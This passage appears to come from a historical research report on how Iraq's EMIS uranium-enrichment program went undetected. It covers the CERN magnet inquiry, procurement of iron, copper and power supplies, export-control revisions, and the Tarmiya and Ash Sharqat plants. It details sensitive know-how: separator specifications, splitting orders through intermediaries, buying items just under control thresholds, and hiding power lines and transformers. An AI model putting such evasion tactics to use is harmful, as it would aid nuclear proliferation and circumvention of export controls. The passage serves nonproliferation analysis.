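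If Hamza is right, the questions about NA10 were part of a longer effort to learn magnet design from CERN. But other former insiders have disputed his honesty and his role in the program. He also gave this interview four years after the *Journal de Genève* article, so his account may not be fully independent of Gsponer's.

Iraq dates its decision later. According to Jafar's manuscript, which Erkman and colleagues excerpt, Iraq chose EMIS in late 1981, more than two years after the visit to CERN. Gsponer and Hurni call it implausible that the calutron effort began only after Israel bombed Osirak. They argue that the engineer's understanding of such an unusual magnet shows that Iraq had already done considerable theoretical work.

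These accounts are compatible if the visit belonged to an exploratory phase. Iraq then detained Jafar, who had sent the engineer, from January 1980 until September 1981. An intelligence agency that followed up the clue in 1980, while he was in custody, would have found no separators and no plant, and might reasonably have ended its inquiry.

### Why Gsponer did not publish until 1995

Gsponer left CERN in 1980 and helped found a peace research institute in Geneva. That July he drafted a paper on accelerators, fusion and nuclear weapons for a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons. In the chapter on enrichment, he described EMIS as expensive but within reach of many countries because it used familiar technology, and he predicted that a plant would be very hard to conceal. To illustrate the method's appeal, he mentioned that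 Iraq had recently shown "strong interest in the technology of large magnets."

This passage is the best evidence that Gsponer made the connection long before the inspectors did. But the draft remained unpublished, and the source for the passage is Gsponer himself, who quoted it in 1995.

After several scientists had commented on the draft, Gsponer cut the whole chapter. The paper was too long and technical for its readers, and he had no source to cite for the statement about Iraq. He also feared that publishing the clue could endanger him and his former colleagues at CERN. In April 1979 saboteurs, whom Gsponer and Hurni identify as Israeli agents, had blown up reactor cores awaiting shipment to Iraq from a French port. In June 1980 someone in France killed an Egyptian chemist who was working for Iraq.

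He sent the shortened paper to the heads of the conference delegations. Three American journals rejected it. One of them, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, later accepted a commentary by him for its May 1982 issue and sent him proofs, but never printed it or explained why. Gsponer and Hurni say it may have been censored. But the one paragraph they think could have provoked this is about particle beams, fusion and lasers, and doesn't mention Iraq or calutrons. Robert Mozley, a Stanford researcher who reviewed their report, did not believe there was a conspiracy. He thought publishers were reluctant to accept new ideas from people who were not famous.

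Gsponer later complained that nobody listened, but he had publicly warned only that accelerator technology could spread nuclear weapons. He removed the specific warning about Iraq before delegates or editors saw the paper. By his account, only readers of the draft received it.

After the discovery of Iraq's calutrons in 1991, he no longer saw a reason to stay silent, but he was living in Mauritius and recovering from cancer treatment. He returned to Geneva in January 1995 and spoke to Erkman in time for that year's treaty conference. The full report came out that October in an edition of thirty copies, and he put it online in 2001.

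### Whether Western governments already knew

Gsponer and Hurni go much further than the CERN episode and do not believe that Western intelligence was surprised in 1991. They argue that a program that cost more than $10 billion and employed at least 10,000 people could hardly have stayed hidden, and that more than a few isolated individuals probably knew of Iraq's interest in calutrons. They point to President Bush's prewar warnings about an Iraqi bomb, and think that some allies would have joined the war only if they had been shown the full program. They propose that Western governments let the program grow until it could justify military action, then used the inspections to cover up how much they had known.

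The argument from size is weaker than it looks because Gsponer and Hurni's figures cover the whole nuclear program, not just EMIS. A larger program leaves more traces, but someone still has to interpret each one.

Bush did not need to know about calutrons to issue his warnings either, because Iraq could have made a crude bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel much sooner than with uranium from any enrichment plant.

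Gsponer and Hurni's chronology also overstates how long the agencies had to detect the program. It dates Iraq's pilot calutron plant to 1981, but Iraq's first separator did not work until 1986. It dates the first installations at Tarmiya to 1989, but the first machines arrived there in early 1990, only six months before Iraq invaded Kuwait.

The motive they suggest is also hard to reconcile with Western governments' silence in the autumn of 1990. Bush was looking for support at home and abroad, and many independent experts thought he was exaggerating the nuclear danger. Evidence of a secret enrichment plant at Tarmiya would have been the best answer to them. A government might have kept quiet to protect a source, but it is hard to see why it would do so if it had been saving the program up as a pretext for war.

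Ignorance also explains the internal documents better than concealment does. The estimates from 1989 to 1991 were secret papers for officials, so they were not written to mislead the public, and the released parts contain no sign of EMIS. If people elsewhere in government knew about the calutrons, they let their own leaders plan a war on false information. That cannot be ruled out, because censors removed parts of the American papers and an agency may hold a report that never reached the analysts. But showing it would take much more evidence than Gsponer and Hurni provide.

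Gsponer's own reaction is evidence against him here. He heard talk of an Iraqi bomb before the war, but he did not believe Iraq could have made much progress, because otherwise "it would have been known for a long time." By then he suspected that he had exaggerated the importance of the CERN visit. It was a terrible shock to him when he read about the calutrons in *New Scientist* in July 1991. Since he was so surprised even after making the inference in 1979, it is easy to believe that analysts who had never heard of the visit were surprised too.

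A more modest version of the complaint holds up. Gsponer and Hurni quote a 1992 judgment by Albright and Hibbs that Western agencies had known Iraq was trying to enrich uranium but "missed the calutron effort completely." They also quote Albright writing a year later that governments had not pursued leads aggressively and had known enough before August 1990 to justify some kind of intervention. These statements can both be true, because the evidence governments neglected was about the Iraqi projects they knew of, which did not include the calutrons.

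According to Gsponer, Paul Persiani of Argonne National Laboratory in 1992 described unpublished American studies from the late 1970s, which had concluded that a country with a secret weapons program could use calutrons, a mature technology, to turn low-enriched uranium into HEU. The studies show that some American specialists knew of this possible route, though not that they knew of Iraq's plans. That knowledge makes it harder to excuse the absence of EMIS from the intelligence agencies' lists. However, a standard book on enrichment and proliferation, published in 1983, still judged the calutron no longer viable for producing enriched uranium.

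### What Gsponer knew that others did not

Interpreting the clue took more than expertise in either magnets or enrichment. Gsponer knew both the NA10 magnet and the layout of Y-12, and he was already inclined to look for military uses of his field's equipment. Freudenreich knew the magnet better and had heard the questions himself, but he saw nothing remarkable in them. The specialists behind the American studies understood what calutrons could do, but there is no indication that anyone told them about an Iraqi engineer in Geneva. Practical familiarity mattered again in 1991, when veterans of the wartime calutron project recognized Iraqi equipment in photographs.

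The same inclination made Gsponer easy to dismiss. A person who looks for weapons applications everywhere will raise many false alarms, and Steinberger plainly regarded this as one of them. Nobody in 1979 could have known from the visit alone whether Gsponer was right.

The clue could still have been useful if it had reached an intelligence agency, because adding EMIS to the list of methods Iraq might use would have taken almost no effort. Analysts could then have worked out that an electromagnetic plant would require very large pieces of iron for the magnets, copper for the coils, and stable high-voltage power supplies, and watched to see whether Iraq tried to buy them.

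## The purchases of iron, copper and power supplies

Iraq bought the iron, copper and power supplies abroad, mostly in Western Europe. The buying started in 1982, according to *EMIS Procurement* (Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, 2003), a web reference from Albright's research institute. Iraq wanted to make most of the large components at home, so it also imported lathes, presses, furnaces and computer-controlled machine tools. When its factories fell behind, it ordered parts from foreign firms.

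Much of the record comes from Iraqi officials, who were still hiding their suppliers months after the program came to light. By November 1991 they had removed most of the procurement papers, taken makers' name tags off equipment and filed off serial numbers. In its report on the eighth inspection, the IAEA (1991) described a piece of equipment on which someone had painted over purchase data that the previous team had noticed in October. The known totals are therefore more likely too low than too high.

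### Iron from six European firms

Soft iron makes a good electromagnet core because it magnetizes easily and quickly loses its magnetism when the current stops. Tarmiya's 90 planned separators needed about 10,000 tonnes of it, in pole pieces that shape the magnetic field and return irons that carry the field back around the outside. Iraq bought more than 5,600 tonnes from six European companies, including 3,600 tonnes for Tarmiya. It planned to make the rest at a foundry that opened in 1988 at Nassr, a state engineering enterprise. The foreign contract for the foundry did not cover the know-how for iron of this quality, and Nassr did not produce any until June 1990. Iraq later declared about 2,000 tonnes of its own iron for Tarmiya, which together with the imports for Tarmiya came to a little over half of what the plant needed.

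Davis and Kay report magnet pole tips 4.5 meters across, and a complete magnet with its coil weighed more than 50 tons. Iraq ordered the iron in rough form and finished it domestically.

Iraq's State Establishment for Electrical Industries ordered six iron pieces from a large Western European foundry, which shipped them straight to Iraq. At about the same time, a European company ordered 28 large iron pieces from the same foundry. Six of them had the same specifications as the Iraqi order, and another twelve were each half of such a piece. Inspectors concluded that these 18 pieces and the original six were cores for the R120 magnets. The remaining ten were parts of return irons. The foundry sent the second order to a German seaport, where it was rerouted to Iraq.

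The foundry had supplied 18 cores, counting two halves as one, which was far too few for 70 first-stage separators. Its managers told the IAEA that the European company, which turned out to be an intermediary, would have ordered more if they could have met its schedule. Inspectors had also seen more pieces in Iraq than these orders covered, so they suspected that other foundries had similar contracts.

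The managers could have noticed that two customers wanted the same unusual piece and guessed that both orders were for Iraq, but they would still not have known what the piece was for. A state electrical company has ordinary uses for soft iron, and the pieces got their final shape only in an Iraqi workshop. The IAEA accepted that the foundry might have known who the customer was, but found that the unfinished iron gave "no clue" to its use. The agency judged suppliers of centrifuge equipment more harshly, because some of their machines came with fittings that had only one likely purpose.

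### Copper from one Finnish firm

The magnet coils required hollow copper conductor, so that water running through it could carry away the heat from a very large current. Iraq could not make this conductor, and between 1983 and 1990 it received about 800 tonnes from a single company, Outokumpu in Finland. It had ordered 600 tonnes for the production separators and had received about 540 when the UN embargo began in August 1990, almost enough for the whole of Tarmiya.

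These orders worried Iraqi officials because the conductor was so specialized. As far as they could tell, the company never became suspicious.

### Power supplies and the Voltronics sale

Tarmiya needed almost 1,500 power supplies, or about 16 for each separator. Few companies made the specialized high-voltage type, and the Iraqis feared that a large order would alert the supplier's government. They bought about 40 for the R120 separators, in small lots from seven firms in Germany, Denmark, Italy and the United States, and copied several of the designs. Most parts for the copies also came from abroad, but they were cheap and easy to obtain.

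One of the seven firms, the American company Universal Voltronics, agreed in December 1988 to sell six power supplies to Iraq's General Directorate for Industrial Supply, nominally part of the Ministry of Industry. The contract was worth about $1 million and included spare parts and two weeks of training for up to three Iraqi engineers. A Baghdad bank arranged payment by letter of credit to a bank in New York, and the power supplies apparently arrived in 1989.

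The directorate certified in writing that it would use the equipment to develop radio-frequency generators and heating equipment and to test components at high voltage. All of these uses require high-voltage supplies, and Voltronics accepted the letter as consistent with the general specifications.

Five of the six supplies also had the voltage stability that EMIS requires, because a drifting voltage moves the ion beams off their collectors. Heating equipment does not normally need such a steady voltage, but a test laboratory might. The specification was therefore a weak clue, and someone at Voltronics would have had to think of EMIS to interpret it. The Iraqis copied these supplies for the program, and a senior official called them "very useful ones."

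Besides avoiding exposure, Iraq may have copied the power supplies to save money. At the Voltronics price of roughly $170,000 each, 1,500 supplies would have cost about $250 million, more than twice the value of the Yugoslav contract to build Tarmiya. That is an upper limit, since the price included training and spares and many of the 1,500 were presumably simpler models, but a government that could make its own supplies still had good financial reasons to do so.

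### Why no one raised an alarm

No country's nuclear export control list included the main EMIS components in the 1980s. Firms could sell them without applying for a nuclear export license, so no official had to ask what Iraq wanted them for. Davis and Kay describe all the materials, machine tools, vacuum components and electronics as uncontrolled items that any research laboratory could buy. The Iraqis paid attention to the lists. For their collectors, for example, they chose graphite just below nuclear grade, which required no export permit.

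Each seller also saw only its own part of the program. A foundry knew about iron and Voltronics knew about six power supplies, and each had a plausible civilian explanation for its order. Using an intermediary hid the total even better, because the foundry's larger order looked like a sale between two European firms. Iraq's own factories knew little more. Their managers told inspectors that people who did not identify themselves had brought drawings and materials, then taken everything away when the work was done. The managers had reasons to plead ignorance, but several gave the same account, independently of the foreign suppliers.

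Scattered orders do not explain why the copper raised no suspicion, however. Outokumpu supplied nearly all the conductor for an industrial enrichment plant, and could see from its own records how much it had sold. It had no reason to connect hollow copper with uranium. Governments could have given it one, but their analysts were not thinking about electromagnetic enrichment either.

Even if export controls had covered EMIS equipment such as stable power supplies, officials might well have approved the sales. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* analyzes the 771 licenses that the US Commerce Department approved for Iraq between 1985 and August 1990. The interagency group responsible for nuclear exports reviewed only 24 of them. Commerce sent that group an application for a $24,390 computer for Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission, but not one for a $2.8 million computer for the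 same buyer. In early 1989 the CIA called the export agencies to a special meeting on Iraq, and Commerce declined to attend because its "judgment might be contaminated." The Wisconsin Project wanted Congress to take this licensing away from Commerce, but its counts come from the department's own list.

The vacuum pumps that American officials blocked in 1990 were an exception, because centrifuges need a vacuum too. But centrifuge plants don't need giant iron castings or hundreds of tonnes of hollow copper, so the centrifuge theory gave officials no reason to notice Iraq's two heaviest purchases.

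### Whether the totals should have aroused suspicion

Davis and Kay call it an open question whether the quantities Iraq bought should have made intelligence agencies wonder about its intentions. The answer differs for iron, copper and power supplies.

The amount of iron was not remarkable. Iraq bought 5,600 tonnes, enough for a cube about 9 meters on a side, over several years while it was building up heavy industry. The kind of iron was more informative. The rough shape of the pieces may have given no clue, but a buyer who insists on soft iron in pieces several meters across is probably building large magnets.

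At Tarmiya's ratio, the 40 imported power supplies were enough for only two or three separators. Because Iraq was making the rest itself, someone with a complete record of its imports could have mistaken these supplies for the equipment of a modest physics laboratory.

The copper was the best warning. Specialized conductor for powerful water-cooled coils has few uses, such as accelerator magnets and some industrial furnaces. Iraq had no large accelerator, yet it had ordered 600 tonnes. An order that size justified asking what the coils were for, though it did not prove that Iraq was enriching uranium. Iraqi officials evidently saw this too, since they worried about the copper orders but had little to fear from the iron orders.

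Considering the purchases together would have narrowed the possibilities much further. Soft iron and hollow copper together indicate large electromagnets, and very stable high-voltage supplies and high-vacuum pumps indicate beams of charged particles. A research accelerator needs the same materials and equipment, but usually not dozens of identical magnets. An analyst who already considered EMIS a possible method should have seen it as a leading explanation for that combination.

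No agency is known to have compiled those figures. To do so, officials would have had to question firms in several countries about legal sales of goods that needed no export license, and they would have needed a reason to single out iron and copper from Iraq's other imports. So the totals could not have raised the first suspicion, except perhaps at Outokumpu, but they could have quickly confirmed an existing one. In the late 1980s, officials could have tested Gsponer's inference with a few inquiries to foundries and copper manufacturers.

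Analysts could also read too much into purchases, as the Americans did in 2002 with Iraq's aluminum tubes. The reasonable response to the purchase of 600 tonnes of copper would have been to investigate the buyer and look for the building where the coils were going.

### What changed on the control lists

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting governments, keeps a "trigger list" of nuclear goods that its members agree to export only under IAEA safeguards. The group revised the list in 1992, a year after inspectors found Iraq's separators. The revised list, published in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1992), has a general heading for equipment "especially designed or prepared" to separate uranium isotopes. That heading includes entries for centrifuges, gaseous diffusion and two methods that use fast-moving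 gas, but none for electromagnetic separation (EMIS). A complete separator might have fallen under the general heading, but an export official checking a magnet part would have found no mention of magnets of this kind.

The same revision created a second list, for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* puts the list at about 65 items. Dual-use controls better suit a program like Iraq's, which relied on goods that industry and laboratories buy every day.

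The trigger lists gained a separate section on EMIS in the spring of 1994. The Zangger Committee, a group of exporters that interprets the export rules of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, set out the items in IAEA's *Communications Received from Member States Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1994). The Nuclear Suppliers Group amended its section on isotope separation at the same time, and its members announced the change in IAEA's *Communications Received from Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1994).

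The Zangger text covers separators, ion collectors and vacuum housings, along with these components:

- ion sources that can deliver a total beam of at least 50 milliamps;
- magnet pole pieces more than 2 meters in diameter;
- high-voltage supplies of at least 20,000 volts and 1 amp, steady to better than 0.01% over eight hours;
- magnet power supplies of at least 500 amps at 100 volts or more, with the same steadiness.

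An R120 was well within this range, with a planned beam of 600 milliamps, an accelerating voltage of 35,000 volts and pole tips 4.5 meters across. The 0.01% limit also makes physical sense, because a voltage change of that size would move the R120's beam by only about a tenth of a millimeter at the collector, far less than the gap between the two isotopes.

The new entries would have caught some of Iraq's purchases more easily than others. They apply to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for EMIS, so a customs officer looking at a rough casting would still have had to recognize it as a future pole piece. IAEA's *Nuclear Transfers* (1995), a revision of the suppliers' guidelines, addresses part of this problem with the principle that exporters should not defeat the controls by transferring component parts. Hollow copper conductor has no entry. The centrifuge section includes a remark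 that quantities can be an important indication of end use, but the electromagnetic section does not, although the remark would have applied just as well there.

Governments have since written these items into national law. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission includes electromagnetic separators and their components in its export licensing rules.

The IAEA also gained a way to add up sales from different countries. In 1997 it adopted the model Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access in countries that accept it. Those countries must report exports of the equipment listed in its second annex. *Part II Extracts from Annex II to the Additional Protocol*, in British regulations, reproduces the list, which has a section on isotope separation plants, including EMIS plants. Countries must also confirm imports of listed equipment if the IAEA asks, and the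 first annex requires them to declare factories that make electromagnetic separators. If Iraq had accepted the protocol and told the truth, it would have declared its workshops. Neither annex lists hollow copper conductor or ordinary iron castings, so suppliers' governments would still not have to report sales like those that provided materials for Tarmiya's magnets.

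## The buildings and power supply at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat

The coils were going to Tarmiya, a site of about 800,000 square meters near the Tigris. Davis and Kay place it 45 kilometers north of Baghdad, while the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group in Washington, puts it 30 kilometers to the northwest. The IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991), on the agency's first two postwar inspections, gives coordinates about 30 kilometers due north of the city center. By all three accounts the plant was close to the capital, and it stood on a plain where satellites could easily photograph it.

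### What the buildings looked like

The largest building, which inspectors numbered 33, measured about 80 by 120 meters and was to hold the 70 first-stage separators. A long transformer building stood on either side of it. A smaller hall, building 245, had a similar arrangement for the 20 second-stage separators. Workers in nearby chemical buildings were to wash uranium off the separator parts, recover it and prepare it for reuse.

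Inside building 33, two parallel platforms stood about 3 meters above the floor, each 5 meters wide and 60 meters long. The inspectors thought there was room for about 100 separators. Iraq's ambassador to the United Nations, Al-Anbari (1991), gave a maximum of 70, in two rows of 35, in *Lettre datée du 7 août 1991, adressée au Secrétaire général*. A row of 35 on a 60-meter platform leaves about 1.7 meters for each separator, but the magnet poles were 4.5 meters across. The magnets must therefore have stood on edge, like coins in a roll, with a separator in each gap. This would explain why the first eight separators had nine magnets.

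None of this was visible from outside. A satellite photograph would have shown the roof of a large hall, two long, narrow buildings beside it and some smaller industrial buildings. The hall's size was not distinctive either. The two main buildings at Furat, where Iraq was preparing to manufacture centrifuges, each measured about 100 by 80 meters, according to the IAEA's *Informe de la cuarta inspección efectuada por el OIEA en el Iraq* (1991). Outsiders did not know before the war that Furat was part of the nuclear program, and allied aircraft never attacked it.

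Large transformers are often easy to recognize because they stand in open yards with overhead lines running to them. The main ones at Tarmiya stood indoors. Davis and Kay published a photograph of one transformer building that had 64 doors, each with a one-megawatt transformer behind it. From a distance, the building could have passed for a row of garages or storerooms.

Analysts also look for signs that a government is protecting a site. Tarmiya had no air defenses and lacked the rings of fences that usually surround a sensitive plant. Inspectors later found that the whole surrounding area was a military exclusion zone, so guards could turn people away well before they reached the buildings. FAS says the zone made defenses at the site unnecessary. That is convincing for fences, but an exclusion zone does not stop aircraft, and Iraq had already lost the Osirak reactor to an air raid. Leaving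 out anti-aircraft guns, which would have marked Tarmiya as important, was a gamble that nobody would identify the plant.

Iraq fitted the chemical buildings with very large air filters. According to FAS, the exhaust was triple-filtered so that no traces would escape and reveal the plant. The IAEA inspectors thought the filters were meant partly to keep isotopic traces inside and partly to save valuable enriched uranium. Any plant handling this material would want good filters, so their presence does not prove an intent to deceive.

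The filters also cannot explain why outsiders missed the plant before 1991, because the permanent chemical buildings had not started operating before the bombing. Workers washed the other parts in a temporary installation at Tarmiya and sent the graphite collectors back to Tuwaitha, where staff recovered the enriched uranium. The filters would have mattered later, if Iraq had finished the plant and someone had taken samples nearby.

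### How electricity reached the plant

The sources broadly agree on how much power the halls could receive. Davis and Kay count 132 one-megawatt transformers beside building 33, although two buildings with 64 doors each would hold only 128 at one per door. They also count 25 transformers of one to two megawatts for the second-stage hall, for a total of 157 to 182 megawatts. The IAEA inspectors independently put the supply at more than 100 megawatts for building 33 and about 40 for building 245.

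There is less agreement about the substation that supplied the transformers:

| Source | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Davis and Kay | 175 megawatts | On the site, with a 30-kilovolt underground line from a major substation several kilometers away |
| FAS | 150 megawatts | Several kilometers away, with a 30-kilovolt underground line to the site |
| Albright | Not given | About half a kilometer from Tarmiya, with buried lines |

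The most likely explanation is that the plant had two substations, a nearer one that distributed power to the halls and a farther one that connected the plant to the national grid. On a site this large, a substation half a kilometer from the main hall could count as either on the site or just outside it. FAS may have listed the nearer substation's capacity as that of the farther one. The transformers' combined capacity does not settle whether 150 or 175 megawatts is correct, because engineers do not expect every transformer to run at full load at once.

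All three sources say Iraq buried the power lines, and Albright says it did so to conceal how much electricity the plant used. Delivering 150 megawatts or more at 30 kilovolts takes roughly 3,000 amps, several times what one buried cable normally carries, so Iraq presumably laid a bundle of cables. Overhead lines would have been cheaper and easier to repair, but an analyst could have followed them across a photograph to the plant and estimated their capacity from the towers and wires. The cable trenches would have been visible while they were open, but they would have looked much like trenches for water pipes.

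FAS says the site had no visible electrical capacity. That is hard to reconcile with the 175-megawatt substation that Davis and Kay describe there, unless Iraq had also put most of the substation's equipment indoors. If the substation stood in the open half a kilometer away, an analyst could have seen it without connecting it to building 33.

### How much electricity Tarmiya used

These figures describe how much electricity the plant could have drawn when finished. Only eight of its 90 separators ever ran, so the figures don't show that foreign agencies overlooked a plant that was using an enormous amount of electricity.

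No source gives the plant's actual consumption, but the transformers allow an estimate. Dividing their 132 megawatts among 70 first-stage separators gives about 1.9 megawatts each. The Tuwaitha building that housed four of the prototypes had a supply of 7.4 megawatts, also about 1.9 megawatts per machine.

The ion beams needed little of that power. A beam current of 0.6 amps at 35 kilovolts takes 21 kilowatts, about 1% of the supply for one separator. The rest was for the magnet coils, ion sources, vacuum pumps and cooling, plus whatever margin the designers had allowed. The copper coils turned their power into heat, so the hall needed a large supply of cooled, purified water.

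At 1.9 megawatts each, eight separators would have drawn about 15 megawatts. This figure is inferred from installed capacity and is probably too high, because it assumes that the machines used all the power available to them. It also applies only to the last four months before the bombing, since the first separator started on 23 February 1990 and the eighth on 10 September. Even then the machines often stood idle or failed during start-up. Iraqi staff told the IAEA that only about 30% of the runs reached production levels. Average consumption was probably well below 15 megawatts, although it did not fall in proportion to output, because the magnets and pumps would still have used power during failed runs.

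Iraq's grid could easily supply this. In 1990 the country had roughly 9,000 megawatts of generating capacity and a peak demand of about 5,000. Eight separators running at full power would have added 0.3% to that peak, too little to stand out from ordinary changes in demand. Even the completed plant, drawing 175 megawatts, would have added only 3.5%. Iraq's spare capacity was more than 20 times the completed plant's draw, which is consistent with Davis and Kay's remark that the country's hydroelectric stations stood idle much of the time. An analyst studying national electricity figures would have had little chance of noticing Tarmiya in 1990, and not much better a chance after the plant was completed.

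The plant also released little heat. Almost all the electricity a separator uses becomes heat, which the cooling system releases into air or water. A finished Tarmiya would have released well over 100 megawatts at full load, which analysts might have seen in infrared images. In 1990 it released at most 15 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories.

Before the war, then, there was no huge power draw to overlook, but the installed supply was extraordinary for a factory of that size. The first inspectors quickly noticed the electrical equipment when they walked through the buildings. Finding it from abroad would have required photographs of the construction, information from the equipment suppliers, or a source on the site. The same difference between installed and used power affects the search for AI data centers, which can have a large grid connection long before they are filled with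 chips.

### What a centrifuge plant would have used

Analysts who expected centrifuges would have had little reason to connect the power supply with enrichment, even if they had known its size. A centrifuge plant with Tarmiya's planned output would have used very little electricity.

The comparison uses the separative work unit (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort. Making one kilogram of 93% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 200 SWU if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. Tarmiya's goal of 15 kilograms a year therefore required about 3,000 SWU a year.

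Iraq's own centrifuge figures give a similar result. The IAEA calculated that Iraq would have needed 1,600 to 2,000 centrifuges to make 25 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium a year, so 15 kilograms would have taken 960 to 1,200. The Iraqis had achieved about 1.9 SWU a year with a test machine and hoped to reach 2.7. At 2.7 SWU each, those 960 to 1,200 machines would provide between 2,600 and 3,200 SWU a year.

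Modern centrifuge plants use about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, and early designs used up to a few hundred. Large gaseous diffusion plants used about 2,500. The EMIS figure in the table below is based on an assumed average draw of 100 megawatts for the finished Tarmiya plant, a little over half its installed capacity.

| Method | Kilowatt-hours per SWU | Average power for 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year |
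|---|---|---|
| Modern centrifuges | 50 | 17 kilowatts |
| Early centrifuges | 300 | 100 kilowatts |
| Gaseous diffusion, large plant | 2,500 | 860 kilowatts |
| EMIS, estimated for Tarmiya | 290,000 | 100 megawatts |

The EMIS estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more, and a small centrifuge plant with inexperienced operators might use far more power than the table shows. But even at one kilowatt per centrifuge, including pumps, cooling and lighting, a plant with 1,200 centrifuges would have drawn 1.2 megawatts, less than the capacity Iraq had installed at Tarmiya for a single separator.

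With Tarmiya's 175-megawatt supply, even inefficient centrifuges could have made more than 25 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for well over 1,000 bombs. Nobody believed Iraq was attempting anything on that scale, so an analyst who knew about the supply would have had good reason to conclude that the plant was not for centrifuges. An analyst who had no other enrichment method in mind would probably have classed it as heavy industry.

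Of the enrichment methods on their lists, analysts associated only diffusion with heavy power use. Diffusion plants had this reputation because the United States and other countries built them to do millions of SWU a year. A plant for one bomb a year could be much smaller, although Iraq's first would surely have been less efficient than an American one. The association may explain why the specialist who studied the site beside Iraq's hydroelectric plants suggested diffusion as well as centrifuges. Heavy power use could therefore make analysts suspect enrichment, but it would not lead them to EMIS, the method Iraq was using, unless they had already thought of it.

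EMIS needs many identical machines, each with its own large and steady power supply, and chemical buildings to recover the uranium. At Tarmiya, more than 120 matching transformers stood along two sides of one hall, next to buildings for wet chemistry. IAEA inspectors identified this combination of exceptional electrical power and chemical processing as the site's unusual feature. An analyst who had thought of EMIS could have estimated from the transformers alone that the hall was meant for several dozen large separators.

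### What the Yugoslav builders knew

Among foreigners, the people who installed Tarmiya's power supply knew the most about it. Iraq gave the work to FDSP, a Yugoslav state company that specialized in building factories for military industries. FDSP hired another Yugoslav firm, EMO-Ohrid, to supply and install the electrical equipment. At Iraq's request, FDSP also bought equipment from Western European suppliers, and the German company Siemens was one of the largest.

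Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks says that the parties signed the contract in 1986 and that the project ran from that September until September 1990. Albright dates the contract to April 1987, based on an Iraqi document that inspectors seized. They could both be right if design work began in 1986 and the main construction contract followed. The seized document makes the later signing date better supported, and its 37-month schedule would have ended in May 1990, close to when the work stopped. The UN embargo ended the project when nearly all the buildings were complete.

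On paper, the customer was Auqba bin Nafi, an Iraqi state engineering company. It told FDSP that Tarmiya would manufacture heavy military equipment in large workshops, whose machine tools needed a lot of electricity. This cover story was well chosen because the military purpose explained the secrecy and the machine tools explained the power supply. FDSP had built such plants for Iraq before.

Iraq also restricted what the builders could learn. FDSP's engineers had to draw up the designs in Auqba bin Nafi's offices, and the drawings never left the premises. If someone asked what a building was for, the Iraqis called it a "technological hall" or something similarly vague. The Yugoslavs could not go back into a group of buildings after finishing it and handing it over, so they never saw a separator.

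At first, the nuclear program had no direct contact with FDSP. The nuclear program's engineer passed instructions through a senior engineer at Auqba bin Nafi. The Yugoslavs noticed that the senior engineer often had to consult someone else before answering technical questions, and they concluded that another company, probably from Western Europe, was supplying the technology. To speed things up, the nuclear engineer later posed as Auqba bin Nafi's new supervisor and dealt with the Yugoslavs himself.

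The electrical engineers had the figures they needed to discredit the cover story with a simple calculation. A large machine tool might have a motor of about 100 kilowatts, so using 132 megawatts would take more than 1,300 of them. Building 33 had a floor area of about 9,600 square meters, which leaves about 7 square meters for each machine, far too little for one that shapes heavy military equipment. Electric furnaces could have used that much power in less space, but a furnace draws power from one or a few large transformers, not from more than a hundred small ones.

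Iraqi officials said that FDSP did not usually ask what particular buildings were for and seemed to have a policy of not asking. This account comes from the people who deceived FDSP, so it may overstate how well their methods worked. But it is plausible, because a contractor that depended on military work had good reason not to question its customers. Finding a flaw in the cover story would also have shown only that the plant was not a workshop. To identify it as an enrichment plant, someone would still have had to think of EMIS.

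The price would not have alarmed the builders either. Iraq set aside roughly $165 million for the buildings, the chemical recovery plant and the power station, so they saw a contract of ordinary size for a large factory. Davis and Kay report a much higher estimated cost of $2–3 billion for the Tarmiya complex, and the IAEA also spoke of several billion, but these estimates presumably included the separators and other equipment. Albright says only that all of Iraq's enrichment work cost more than $1 billion, which is consistent with these estimates.

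The Yugoslav firms were a better potential source of intelligence than the companies that sold iron or copper, because they knew the layout, the electrical supply, the cooling and the chemical buildings. An intelligence officer who asked the right questions could have learned details from an electrician that no satellite could show. The released estimates contain no sign that anyone got such information from the firms' workers.

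### Ash Sharqat

Iraq built the second plant, Ash Sharqat, without foreign contractors. Al Fao, a military engineering company, constructed the buildings and delivered the materials and utilities. No foreign workers like the Yugoslav electricians could therefore have described the plant to someone abroad.

The site was also remote. Thorne describes it as a mountain plateau, and the workers were to live in a housing complex about 18 kilometers away. The town of Ash Sharqat is about 235 kilometers from Tarmiya and 265 from Baghdad. Albright puts the plant 200 kilometers northwest of Baghdad, which is a little low if he measured to the town. Davis and Kay put it 500 kilometers from Tarmiya, which cannot be right, because no part of northern Iraq is that far from Tarmiya in a straight line.

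Because of the terrain, the builders spread the plant over three widely separated sites. An analyst looking at one site would have seen only part of a factory, and would have found it harder to recognize the arrangement that made Tarmiya distinctive, in which halls that used a lot of power stood next to chemical buildings.

The difference between capacity and consumption was most extreme at Ash Sharqat. Iraq apparently installed at least some of the electrical and cooling equipment there, since the IAEA reported after the war that the Iraqis had removed transformers, switchgear and chillers from the two plants for use elsewhere. But with no separators to power, the site consumed little electricity and released no process heat. An inspector who took samples inside the buildings in 1990 would have found no uranium enriched there.

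Ash Sharqat was left with nearly finished industrial buildings whose purpose depended on equipment that Iraq planned to install several years later. This made it easy for Iraq to claim a different purpose afterward. Al-Anbari told the United Nations in August 1991 that Iraq had abandoned Ash Sharqat as an enrichment site once Tarmiya was ready, and had planned to turn it into a plastic-coating plant. But according to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq said in other declarations that workers would begin installing separators at Ash Sharqat after finishing at Tarmiya. Albright's account of the planners' 1990 decision, with its details about housing and staff shortages, agrees with those declarations, so the coating plant looks like another cover story.

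Copying Tarmiya created a weakness, because anyone who recognized the purpose of one plant could search photographs for buildings of the same shapes and find the other. This did not help foreign analysts before the war, because they had recognized neither plant. During the air campaign, Iraq's reaction to a chance strike revealed that Tarmiya was important, and Ash Sharqat was then added to the target list because its buildings matched.

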